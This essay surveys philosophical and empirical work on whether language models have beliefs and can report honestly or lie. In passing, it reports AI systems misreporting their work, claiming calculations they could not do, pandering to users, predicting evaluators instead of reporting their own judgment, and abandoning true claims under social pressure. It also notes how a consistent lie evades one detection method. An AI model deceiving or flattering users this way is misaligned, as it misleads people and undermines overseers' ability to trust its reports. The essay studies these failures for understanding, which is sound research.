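# Does honest reporting by AI require anything like caring about truth?

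## What honesty, lying and belief mean

To report honestly is, roughly, to say what one believes. This idea is easy to apply to people, who have beliefs and can usually tell others what they are. It is harder to apply to a large language model, the kind of text-producing neural network that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build into chatbots. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system believes anything. Researchers still test models for lying, and developers include honesty in the documents that set out how their models should behave.

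Suppose that early in 2023 someone asked a chatbot which country were the football world champions, and it answered France. This was wrong, because France won in 2018 but Argentina won in 2022. The model may have been mistaken. If its training data stopped before the 2022 final, it held an outdated belief and reported it. Or it may have lied, perhaps because the user had mentioned supporting France, but that presupposes that the model had the right answer and gave a different one. It may also have been playing a part, such as a commentator in 2019, in which case the belief belongs to the character and it is unclear whether the model has one of its own. The explanation that presupposes least is that the model was indifferent to the truth. It gave an answer that sounded right in context, and nothing inside it bore on whether the answer was true. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's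 Bullshit* reports that many philosophers put the output of language models in this last category and call it bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without concern for truth.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give this example in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, and they favour the role-play diagnosis even when nobody has asked for a performance. They describe the model as playing a helpful, knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018, with no literal beliefs or intentions of its own. They still think that behaviour can distinguish fabrication, wrong information and deception. If the user regenerates the answer many times, a model that is making things up will give varied answers, while a model with wrong information in its weights will keep giving the same answer. A model in a deceptive role may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to fit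 its story to what each listener knows. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer misleads one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, and a user who plays both buyers can notice that the stories differ.

These tests are useful, but a falsehood told identically to everyone would look like an honest mistake. Halstead and Westover describe a similar difficulty with requests that exceed a model's abilities. Models sometimes claim to have done a calculation that they could not do, and it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination (the confident production of falsehoods), a bias towards pleasing the user, or deception. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often shows that the deception was intentional.

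### True reports and honest reports

A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Since beliefs can be false, an honest statement can be false and a dishonest one can be true. The cases below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

| | Report matches belief | Report does not match belief |
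|---|---|---|
| **Belief is true** | Pavel is travelling to Pinsk and tells Trofim so. Honest and true. | Sophie has homework and tells Nicole that she got none. Dishonest and false. |
| **Belief is false** | George believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and says so, but the enemy has none. Honest and false. | In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins. He tells his guards to look in the cemetery, where the comrade in fact is. Dishonest and true. |

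Pavel's case comes from a joke in which Trofim expects him to lie. Pavel may be counting on that, because if he names his real destination, Trofim will conclude that he is going somewhere else. A report can therefore be honest in this narrow sense and still serve to deceive. Some writers on AI want a wider standard for that reason. *Position* (2026), an argument about which human values AI should follow, also counts strategically incomplete answers as dishonest. But the puzzle about machines arises from the narrow sense, because it requires a belief for the report to match.

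Researchers who measure honesty have to separate it from accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. On such tests, a model that knows more looks more honest, even if it would readily contradict what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction. It reserves "dishonesty" for assertions contrary to what a system internally "believes" (the quotation marks are the document's) and calls the failure to form accurate beliefs "incompetence".

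Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a mathematical definition. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not record, so the system has to infer it. Let *Y* be the quantity in question, *o* what the system observes, and P the probabilities in the system's own model of the world. The answer *y* is honest if and only if, for every alternative *y′*,

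P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | *o*).

The honest answer is the system's own best guess. If the readings make sunshine the most likely state, "sunny" is honest even if the day was overcast. An unqualified "sunny" counts as honest whether the system puts the chance of sunshine at 51 or 99 per cent. The definition also doesn't specify what makes a set of numbers inside a machine the machine's model of the world. Friedl and colleagues represent beliefs this way for their proof and leave the philosophical dispute about AI belief open.

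### Lying, with and without an intention to deceive

On the traditional definition, lying means telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, so Ibbieta lied to his guards even though what he told them was true.

Several philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson's counterexample is a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, in a trial where the evidence is so strong that the witness neither expects nor wants anyone to believe the testimony. Many people would still say that the witness lied. Don Fallis therefore proposed that "you lie when you assert something that you believe to be false", and Roy Sorensen similarly defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. Defenders of the older view reply that the witness does intend to deceive, or that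 testimony under threat of death is not a real assertion.

The dispute matters for machines because an intention to deceive is a demanding condition for them to meet. A system must represent what its listener believes and aim to change it. Researchers tend to drop the condition or leave it unmeasured. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) follows Fallis in dropping it. Ren and colleagues keep it in their definition of lying, but they build it into their test scenarios and do not check for it separately.

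If lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, something else has to separate it from acting and irony. Fallis relies on the idea that a liar "asserts" something, and his first account of asserting required the speaker to believe that a norm against saying false things was in force. Role-play makes this a practical problem for AI. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) observe that a language model will tell a user that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* measures such statements against the assistant's default belief, whatever the character would think. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more doubtful, arguing that when researchers use a prompt to induce a falsehood, the model may be attempting real deception or may simply be following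 an instruction to play a deceptive character. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), which treats dishonesty as a kind of software defect, excludes fiction by definition. It counts a claim as an "honesty bug" only if the situation calls for faithful communication and the claim conflicts with the model's inner judgment at the time. The timing matters because a model may revise its judgment while it reasons.

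All of these definitions require a belief, or something that functions as one. The traditional definition requires the speaker to have a belief and also an intention about the listener's belief. Fallis's requires at least the speaker's belief. Sorensen's formula also makes sense only for speakers that have beliefs. A system with no beliefs does not believe anything it asserts, so the formula would count all its assertions as lies, even the true ones, which is absurd.

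Developers' own standards rest on the same assumption. Anthropic's description of the character it wants for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), requires that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". *Position* instead proposes that a system should not produce outputs that its own probability distributions indicate are false or misleading. Whether that helps depends on what those probabilities are about.

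### How a language model produces text

At the most basic level they are about words. Software divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ).

The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce a whole answer. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". But this is the probability that a word comes next, and a sentence can be a likely continuation without being likely to be true. In a transcript of a flat-earth meeting, for example, false claims about the earth's shape would be likely continuations.

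The probabilities come from the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false. Still, much of the text comes from people who were trying to get things right, and encoding the facts helps the network predict what they wrote.

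As the model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list through many layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the text, whereas the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers who want to know whether a model treats a particular sentence as true therefore look mainly at its activations, often with simple classifiers called probes.

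Because a language model generates text word by word, it can report a choice it never made. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot need not have chosen an object, since it can produce each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its answers just as well. If it had not chosen an object, "I was thinking of a piano" would be false. The problem goes away if the model writes its choice down at the start, for instance in notes that the user does not see.

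A model that has only been pretrained continues any text in the style in which it began. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. This makes models more useful and less offensive, but it also rewards whatever people approve of, which sometimes includes flattery. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that a chatbot trained this way can learn to pander to a user's opinions, and cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose excessive agreeableness the company's evaluations reportedly missed in April 2025.

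Better evaluators would help, but they would not guarantee that a model reports its own judgment. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to say whether computer code is correct. As long as the engineer is right, the model can earn full marks either by giving its own best judgment or by predicting what the engineer will say. The two policies diverge on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system ends up predicting the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour one capable system over another may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. This second result shows that the risk exists but does not estimate how often it occurs in real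 training. A model with a perfect record of true answers may therefore still be saying whatever the evaluator would accept.

### Two senses of "conscious"

This account of the machinery doesn't mention experience. Some philosophers think belief requires experience, while others think experience is irrelevant to belief. Their disagreement is hard to follow without the distinction between two things people call consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995).

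Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. Pain, for example, feels a certain way to the person who has it, and philosophers express this by saying that there is "something it is like" to have a pain. Block gives the example of a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside, and has been for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the sound all along but could not use that experience in reasoning or mention it until noon.

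Access consciousness is that second thing, the availability of a state's content. *In Praise of Poise*, by Stoljar, quotes the original definition, which says the content must be poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block's *Some Concepts of Consciousness* later tightened this, requiring that the content actually be broadcast to the systems that reason and act, not merely available to them. Block's example builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex claim to see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often guess correctly whether an experimenter has shown them an X or an O there. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt these guesses at will. The patient would just know that an X was there, and could use that knowledge, without any visual experience of the X. The perceptual information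 would then be access conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Such patients apparently do not exist, so the example shows at most that access consciousness could occur without phenomenal consciousness. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, may answer that experience is just sufficiently rich access.

### What an honest report takes

Honest reporting needs something like access, because a belief that never reaches speech cannot shape what a speaker says. Honest reporting seems to have four parts, and whether it also needs experience is a separate question for each part.

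To be honest, a speaker must have a belief, meaning a state of taking something to be true. Without one, output can be accurate or inaccurate but neither honest nor dishonest. The speaker must also have access to that belief. An ordinary blindsight patient who says "I see nothing there" is sincere, yet carries information about the X that the statement leaves out. Finally, the belief must guide the words. This condition fails when Sophie knows she has homework and could say so, but says she doesn't. It also fails when words match beliefs only by coincidence, as with a machine that answers "yes" to everything and so matches its beliefs about half the time on a balanced list of questions.

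Finally, something has to maintain the link when a different answer would be rewarded more, as "France" might be by a user who supports France. A single honest statement may not need this if the speaker has no incentive to say something else, but a speaker whom others can rely on does. People are inclined to describe this as caring about the truth.

"Caring about truth" can mean having certain feelings, being bothered by error and deceit and satisfied by getting something right. Caring in this sense requires phenomenal consciousness. The phrase can also mean a standing tendency to seek what is true, hold on to it and report it, whether or not the speaker feels anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes truth-seeking functionally, as questioning one's own representations, looking for evidence against them and revising even core beliefs when such evidence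 turns up. People usually have both the feelings and the tendency, so they rarely need to distinguish the two in everyday talk.

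## What would make a machine's inner state a belief

A system can report honestly only if it has beliefs. John Searle holds that every belief must in principle be accessible to consciousness, but several widely held theories of belief do not mention experience. These theories differ mainly on whether a belief is something inside a system or a pattern in what the system does.

Suppose Ana believes that it is about to rain. On a representational theory, of the kind Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, some state of her brain has the content that it is about to rain, and this state combines with her desire to keep her washing dry to cause her to bring it in. A dispositionalist holds that believing it is about to rain just is being disposed to act accordingly, by bringing in the washing, taking an umbrella and answering "yes" to anyone who asks. Something in her brain must produce these dispositions,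 but it does not matter what. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, Ana has the belief if attributing it to her, along with suitable desires, is the best way to explain and predict what she does.

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains the reasoning behind Dennett's version. To predict a chess program's next move, an opponent has to ask what the program is trying to do and what it takes the position to be. Nobody does this by tracing the currents through its chips, and knowing that its designers built it to play chess doesn't help much. Dennett calls the opponent's approach adopting the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer. He adds that we should ascribe no more content than the predictions need. A thermostat may qualify as a believer, but it cannot tell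 rooms and boilers from anything else it might control, so we should say it believes only that "the something is too something".

The choice of theory determines which evidence matters. To find out whether a language model has beliefs, a representationalist has to look inside it, while a dispositionalist or an interpretationist can rely on its behaviour.

### What the network represents

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) begin by collecting five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and they argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules.

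One condition for belief is that an internal state carries information about the world. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a network that predicts Othello moves, and the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, even if the network never used information about the board. A further condition is therefore that the state affects what the system does. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to encode a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it.

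The third condition is that relations among the states should mirror relations among the things they represent. GPT-3, an early text-only model, could for example work out the numerical colour codes for blues after seeing only examples for reds. The fourth is that some process of selection should explain why the system has the states. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, since it keeps the weights that improve prediction much as evolution keeps useful traits. The fifth, which models least clearly meet, is that the states should take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Some researchers think Othello-GPT picks its moves using thousands of narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour look less psychological.

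They also answer three sceptical challenges. One is that a model trained only on text has never encountered the things it writes about. Bender and Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. When the other islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus supposedly has no idea what it is. Goldstein and Levinstein take no firm view on the octopus, but point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Cats also cause text about cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the model. Many current models also take in images as well as text.

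The second challenge is that models are "stochastic parrots" because developers train them to predict words, not to represent the world. The reply is that encoding facts helps with prediction. The third challenge is that models have simply memorised a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein respond by citing a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It first memorised its examples and failed on new sums, but with more training it developed a general method that solved them.

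In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that describing a model as "just" predicting the next token does not show that it lacks beliefs. The description is true, but a person's behaviour can also be described completely in terms of neurons, and few people conclude from this that nobody believes anything. Describing a model as a next-token predictor also fits every possible output equally well, so it does not help predict which problems the model will solve. They are also cautious about arguments from isolated mistakes. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" largely because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. *Deflating Deflationism* proposes that models may have "F-beliefs" (after Fodor), meaning internal states with the right content and causal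 role, whatever else human belief involves.

These replies remove some objections to the idea that models represent the world, but a model can represent a claim without believing it. A network continuing a fantasy novel, for example, must represent that the dragon is asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in a note that a believer might also need to mark claims internally as true or false and use those marks to choose its words. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this, and only measurements of the models' activations could settle the question.

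### Why action matters

Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about what models are disposed to do. They quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this account, a system with no desires has no beliefs, however much it represents.

Goldstein and Levinstein are not worried by the objection that a chatbot cannot act because it only produces text, since a person who lived entirely through text could still want and believe things. Models also now run software agents that break a task into parts, write code, test it and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and believes that the fault is in a particular file. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user supplies the goal. Each session starts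 afresh, so the agent does not build up a lasting body of beliefs. And its behaviour comes from several sources, including pretraining, later training and instructions from the developer and user, which may not add up to a coherent set of desires.

The last of these seems the most serious. Employees take their goals from other people and still have beliefs, and someone with severe amnesia can still believe that it is raining. But if an agent has no coherent goals, an interpreter has nothing fixed from which to infer its beliefs.

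A related problem is that a slight rewording of a question can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They consider two replies. One is that each session may be a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the answers, in which case the inconsistency would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of belief. This second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because if a model tells one user "yes" and another "no", an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell whether it is hiding an opinion or doesn't have one.

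Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is indecisive. Representationalists also face the problem, because a state that does not steadily guide behaviour may not count as a belief. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists, since researchers can inspect every number inside a network.

### Belief with an asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that relatively easily observed facts about someone settle what they believe, whatever their inner machinery. For example, a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. An alien with all the same dispositions would have the same belief, however different its insides. People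 care what a friend thinks of dungarees because they want to know what she would wear, say and feel. If some people turned out to do all this through a different mechanism, we would still want a word for what they had in common with everyone else.

Feeling revolted is on that list, so Schwitzgebel's account does mention experience. A system without experience would be at best an in-between case, because it would fit one important part of the pattern but not another. He introduces the term belief* to describe such systems. Belief* requires only the behavioural dispositions and whatever thinking can be defined in terms of them. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on this in answering related questions, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary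 evidence.

By this standard, the models of early 2025 had beliefs* about some things and not others. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and correctly changed its answer to cobalt. It is hard to say what the model believed* about the question. Models already answered consistently about familiar facts, such as the capital of France. Schwitzgebel doesn't draw a sharp boundary between the two kinds of case and doesn't think one is needed, because an ascription of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

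He expects people to stop using the asterisk. Someone might move a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. If the robot came back, went to the drawer where the pills had been and asked whether somebody had moved them, almost anyone would say it had believed the pills were still there.

Stability is a harder requirement to meet than one might expect. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, without offering specific evidence against them. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In some conversations, models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that Barcelona was the capital after first accepting that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each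 other. Some newer models held out longer, but for every claim, at least one line of pressure succeeded.

Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the claims they tested are not core beliefs for these models, meaning commitments a believer keeps even when unable to answer a challenge. It is weaker evidence against ordinary belief*. The team was looking for conversations in which the pressure succeeded, so its examples do not show how often that happens. A model that gives in may also be telling the user what the user wants to hear, in which case it is being dishonest and its belief has not changed.

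### The chat game and the missing actor

Some sceptics accept that models have beliefs. Frankish adopts Dennett's approach because it readily counts machines as having beliefs, and he tried it on ChatGPT 3.5 with questions about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. The chatbot said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish argues that the only practical way to predict these answers is to credit the system with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs.

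But Frankish sees no reason to think that the model wants to tell anyone what it believes. People inform and warn each other because they have needs that other people can help to meet, and a language model has no needs. He therefore credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply by the standards of cooperative conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On Frankish's view, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed this and believed that saying so was a good move in the game, but it was not asserting anything.

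If he is right, a model could have beliefs and still be unable to lie, at least on definitions like Don Fallis's, which require the liar to assert something. Its words could still match or fail to match its beliefs, so it could be honest in a thin sense.

Frankish's argument works best for systems that only chat. He ascribes a wider range of desires to people because their words are connected with everything else they do. Coding agents have some of that connection, since an agent that reports a failed test and then repairs the code uses the same information to speak and to act. But it still has no needs of its own, so Frankish could reply that it is only playing a larger game.

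Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, who proposed the role-play account, do not attribute even beliefs to the model. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung compare this to theatre. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he believed Polonius was Claudius, without attributing that belief to the actor. On this account, a chatbot's apparent beliefs likewise belong to the assistant character it has learned to play. A human actor has other beliefs and goals offstage, but for the model it is "role play all the way down". Berger and Dung note that Shanahan's later work may be less sceptical, since it allows that some systems built on language models may be best interpreted as having beliefs and desires.

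Shanahan and colleagues recognise the obvious difficulty that a role normally needs someone to play it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) develops the point. We can predict what a character in a play will do because a writer or actor with a real mind has worked out how such a person would behave. If there is no mind behind a chatbot, something else has to explain why treating it as a believer works so well, possibly its imitation of patterns in human writing. One comparison is the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result usually makes sense although nobody planned it. The comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while searching the web and interpreting pictures.

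### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can measure how well belief predicts a model's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reason that if a model has a degree of belief about something, its answers to different questions on that subject should be consistent. An observer who has seen some of the answers should then be able to predict the others.

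Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which the players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and predicts whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other. They put 16 questions about each case to each model. One required a numerical probability, two required a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

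Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. The second tells it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. These sound different, but they call for the same choice from anyone who simply wants the best result on average. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

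2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 1/3.

In the version with costs, the expected cost is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is better when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which is again *p* > 1/3. In general, a bet at *r* to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). The other sets used odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, for thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief, and they estimate it from the answers. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, where *a*ⱼ = 1 means "yes", they assume that

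logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β sets the tipping point, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For a given tipping point, β determines how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose the tipping point is 1/3. If β is 1, the model says "yes" 33 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 67 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5. If β is 4, the figures are 6 and 94 per cent, which is close to a fixed rule of saying "yes" whenever *z* is above 1/3. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probabilities a model states equal *z* on average, which gives *z* the scale of a probability.

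They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they estimated *z* from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They mainly measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

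The weaker models often treated the matched versions differently. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models do have degrees of belief, since their answers still rise and fall with *z*, but do not reliably turn them into numbers.

For an interpretationist, this is close to direct evidence that capable models have beliefs about questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence of desires, which interpretationists think must accompany beliefs, because the prompts included the stakes for most of the decisions. The questions were also one-off choices, so the experiment did not test whether a model keeps its belief under pressure or acts on it over a long task.

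A representationalist wants more, because *z* is part of the researchers' statistical description and might not correspond to anything in the network. A simple risk calculator could turn a patient's age, weight and medical history into a probability of kidney disease and compare this with whatever threshold it receives. It would pass the kidney test perfectly, but most people would not say that it believes the patient is ill. Dennett might accept it as a very limited believer, like the thermostat. Language models have a better claim to belief, since they do the same for unrelated subjects and work from ordinary prose. But a representationalist would still want to find an internal state that carries the estimate and show that changing that state changes the answers, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires such a state.

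Their method would also miss a consistent lie. If a model understated a risk in all 16 answers, it would appear to have a lower degree of belief. Detecting such a lie requires evidence of belief other than the model's answers.

### Whose belief it would be

Even if something in a chatbot counts as a belief, it is not obvious what holds the belief. It could be the network, a single conversation or the character the network is playing. Frankish rules out the model in the abstract, such as GPT-4 as a design, because abstract things do not cause anything. He assumes the believer is a copy running on a server, but allows that there might be a case for individual chat sessions.

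Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times, without being asked to settle on a number. They then drew five independent probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. If a model simply had a fixed belief about each case, its estimates should not have depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. But the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among estimates for the same case. Estimates that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict estimates that followed another, though usually less well than estimates from the same piece did.

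The network seems to supply a rough opinion that each conversation develops. This may resemble a person changing their mind as they think, except that a network can run many conversations at once, and these can end in opposite conclusions. That makes it harder to say that there is one believer with one current view.

A third candidate is a character that the network simulates. Berger and Dung describe the persona selection view, which Marks and colleagues set out in 2026. On this view, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training shapes one of them, the assistant, into the character users mostly deal with. To predict what a chatbot will do, one should therefore ask what the assistant would do. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any beliefs of its own. One conversation can also involve several characters, as when the assistant plays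 Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black have looked inside models to see whether playing such a role changes what the models represent as true.

Whether beliefs belong to the network or to each conversation affects which statements are dishonest. Suppose two doctors give a chatbot the same patient profile, and it tells one that the patient probably has kidney disease and the other that the patient probably doesn't. If the network has a single belief about the patient, at least one of the statements misreports it, but if each conversation has its own beliefs, both statements may be honest. A researcher who measures a model's belief in one conversation and compares it with a statement from another could therefore mistake a difference in belief between conversations for a lie. It is safer to measure what the model believes in the same conversation, at the point when it makes the statement.

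## Searle's argument that every belief must be open to consciousness

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, John Searle (1990) argued in six steps that every unconscious state with content must in principle be accessible to consciousness. He called this the connection principle. On this view, nothing counts as a belief unless it can become conscious, so neither a machine's behaviour nor its inner workings could be enough to show that it has beliefs. If he was right, a machine that could never be conscious has no beliefs, and so nothing to report honestly.

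Searle holds that people can have beliefs they are not currently thinking about, as long as those beliefs could in principle become conscious. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he compares his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with the fatty coating on the nerve fibres in his brain. Most of the time he is aware of neither. But the belief can come to mind, whereas the coating could never be a conscious thought, even though his thinking depends on it. Repression or brain damage may make it impossible in practice to bring a belief to mind, but Searle still counts it as a belief. He rejects the "deep unconscious", meaning states with content that could not become conscious even in principle. Cognitive scientists postulate many of these, such as rules of grammar that speakers follow but can never notice themselves following.

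### Water and H₂O

The argument depends on a feature of beliefs and desires that Searle calls aspectual shape, which is the way a state presents its object. Suppose that Ida, who is five, believes there is water in the jug and wants some. Water is H₂O, but Ida has never heard of H₂O, so she doesn't believe there is H₂O in the jug and doesn't want any. Her belief and her desire present the stuff in the jug as water, not as H₂O. Shani (2009), in *Representation and aspectual shape*, explains this as a kind of selectivity, in which a state always presents its object as having some but not all of its properties.

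Honest reporting depends on aspectual shape too. If someone asks Ida whether there is H₂O in the jug, her honest answer is that she doesn't know. An observer who described her as believing that there is H₂O in the jug would wrongly conclude that she was hiding something. A statement can match or fail to match a belief only if there is a fact about how the belief presents its object.

### The six steps

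In outline, Searle argues as follows.

1. Some things really have states with content, while others only behave as if they did. Only the real ones are mental.
2. Every state that really has content has an aspectual shape.
3. No description in third-person terms, whether of behaviour or of the brain, fully captures an aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except brain states and processes.
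5. So the idea of an unconscious state with content is the idea of a state that is a possible conscious thought or experience.
6. Unconscious mental states therefore consist of features of the brain that are capable of causing conscious thoughts.

Searle distinguishes real content from as-if content because, he says, everything would have a mind if as-if descriptions were literally true. One could, for example, describe water running downhill as trying to reach the bottom and calculating the easiest route round the rocks. Searle thinks that unconscious beliefs have real content. When Ida is asleep and her father says she believes there is water in the jug, he means it literally. If he didn't, his statement would not explain anything she does later. This view already departs from Dennett's intentional stance.

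The argument depends mainly on its third step, that behaviour cannot settle the aspect under which someone wants something. When Ida reaches for the jug, she is reaching for water and also for H₂O, and the same is true of anything else she might do to get a drink. Asking her doesn't help, because even if she says yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H₂O?", her behaviour leaves open what she means by "water" and "H₂O". On Searle's view, no amount of behaviour would constitute the fact that she wants the stuff under one aspect and not the other, so the problem is not a shortage of evidence.

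Searle says the same about the brain. With a perfect scanner, which he calls a brain-o-scope, a scientist could tell that Ida wants water and not H₂O. But the scientist would still be inferring the desire from the firing of her neurons, using some law that connects the two. A chemical and electrical description of the neurons does not by itself describe what she wants.

The fourth step creates a puzzle. In dreamless sleep Ida still believes that there is water in the jug, and the belief still has its aspectual shape, but her head contains only neurons at work, and there is no aspectual shape at that level. Searle's solution is that the neurons can make her think consciously of the jug as containing water. He compares this with calling a substance poison because of what it can do, even while it sits on a shelf harming no one.

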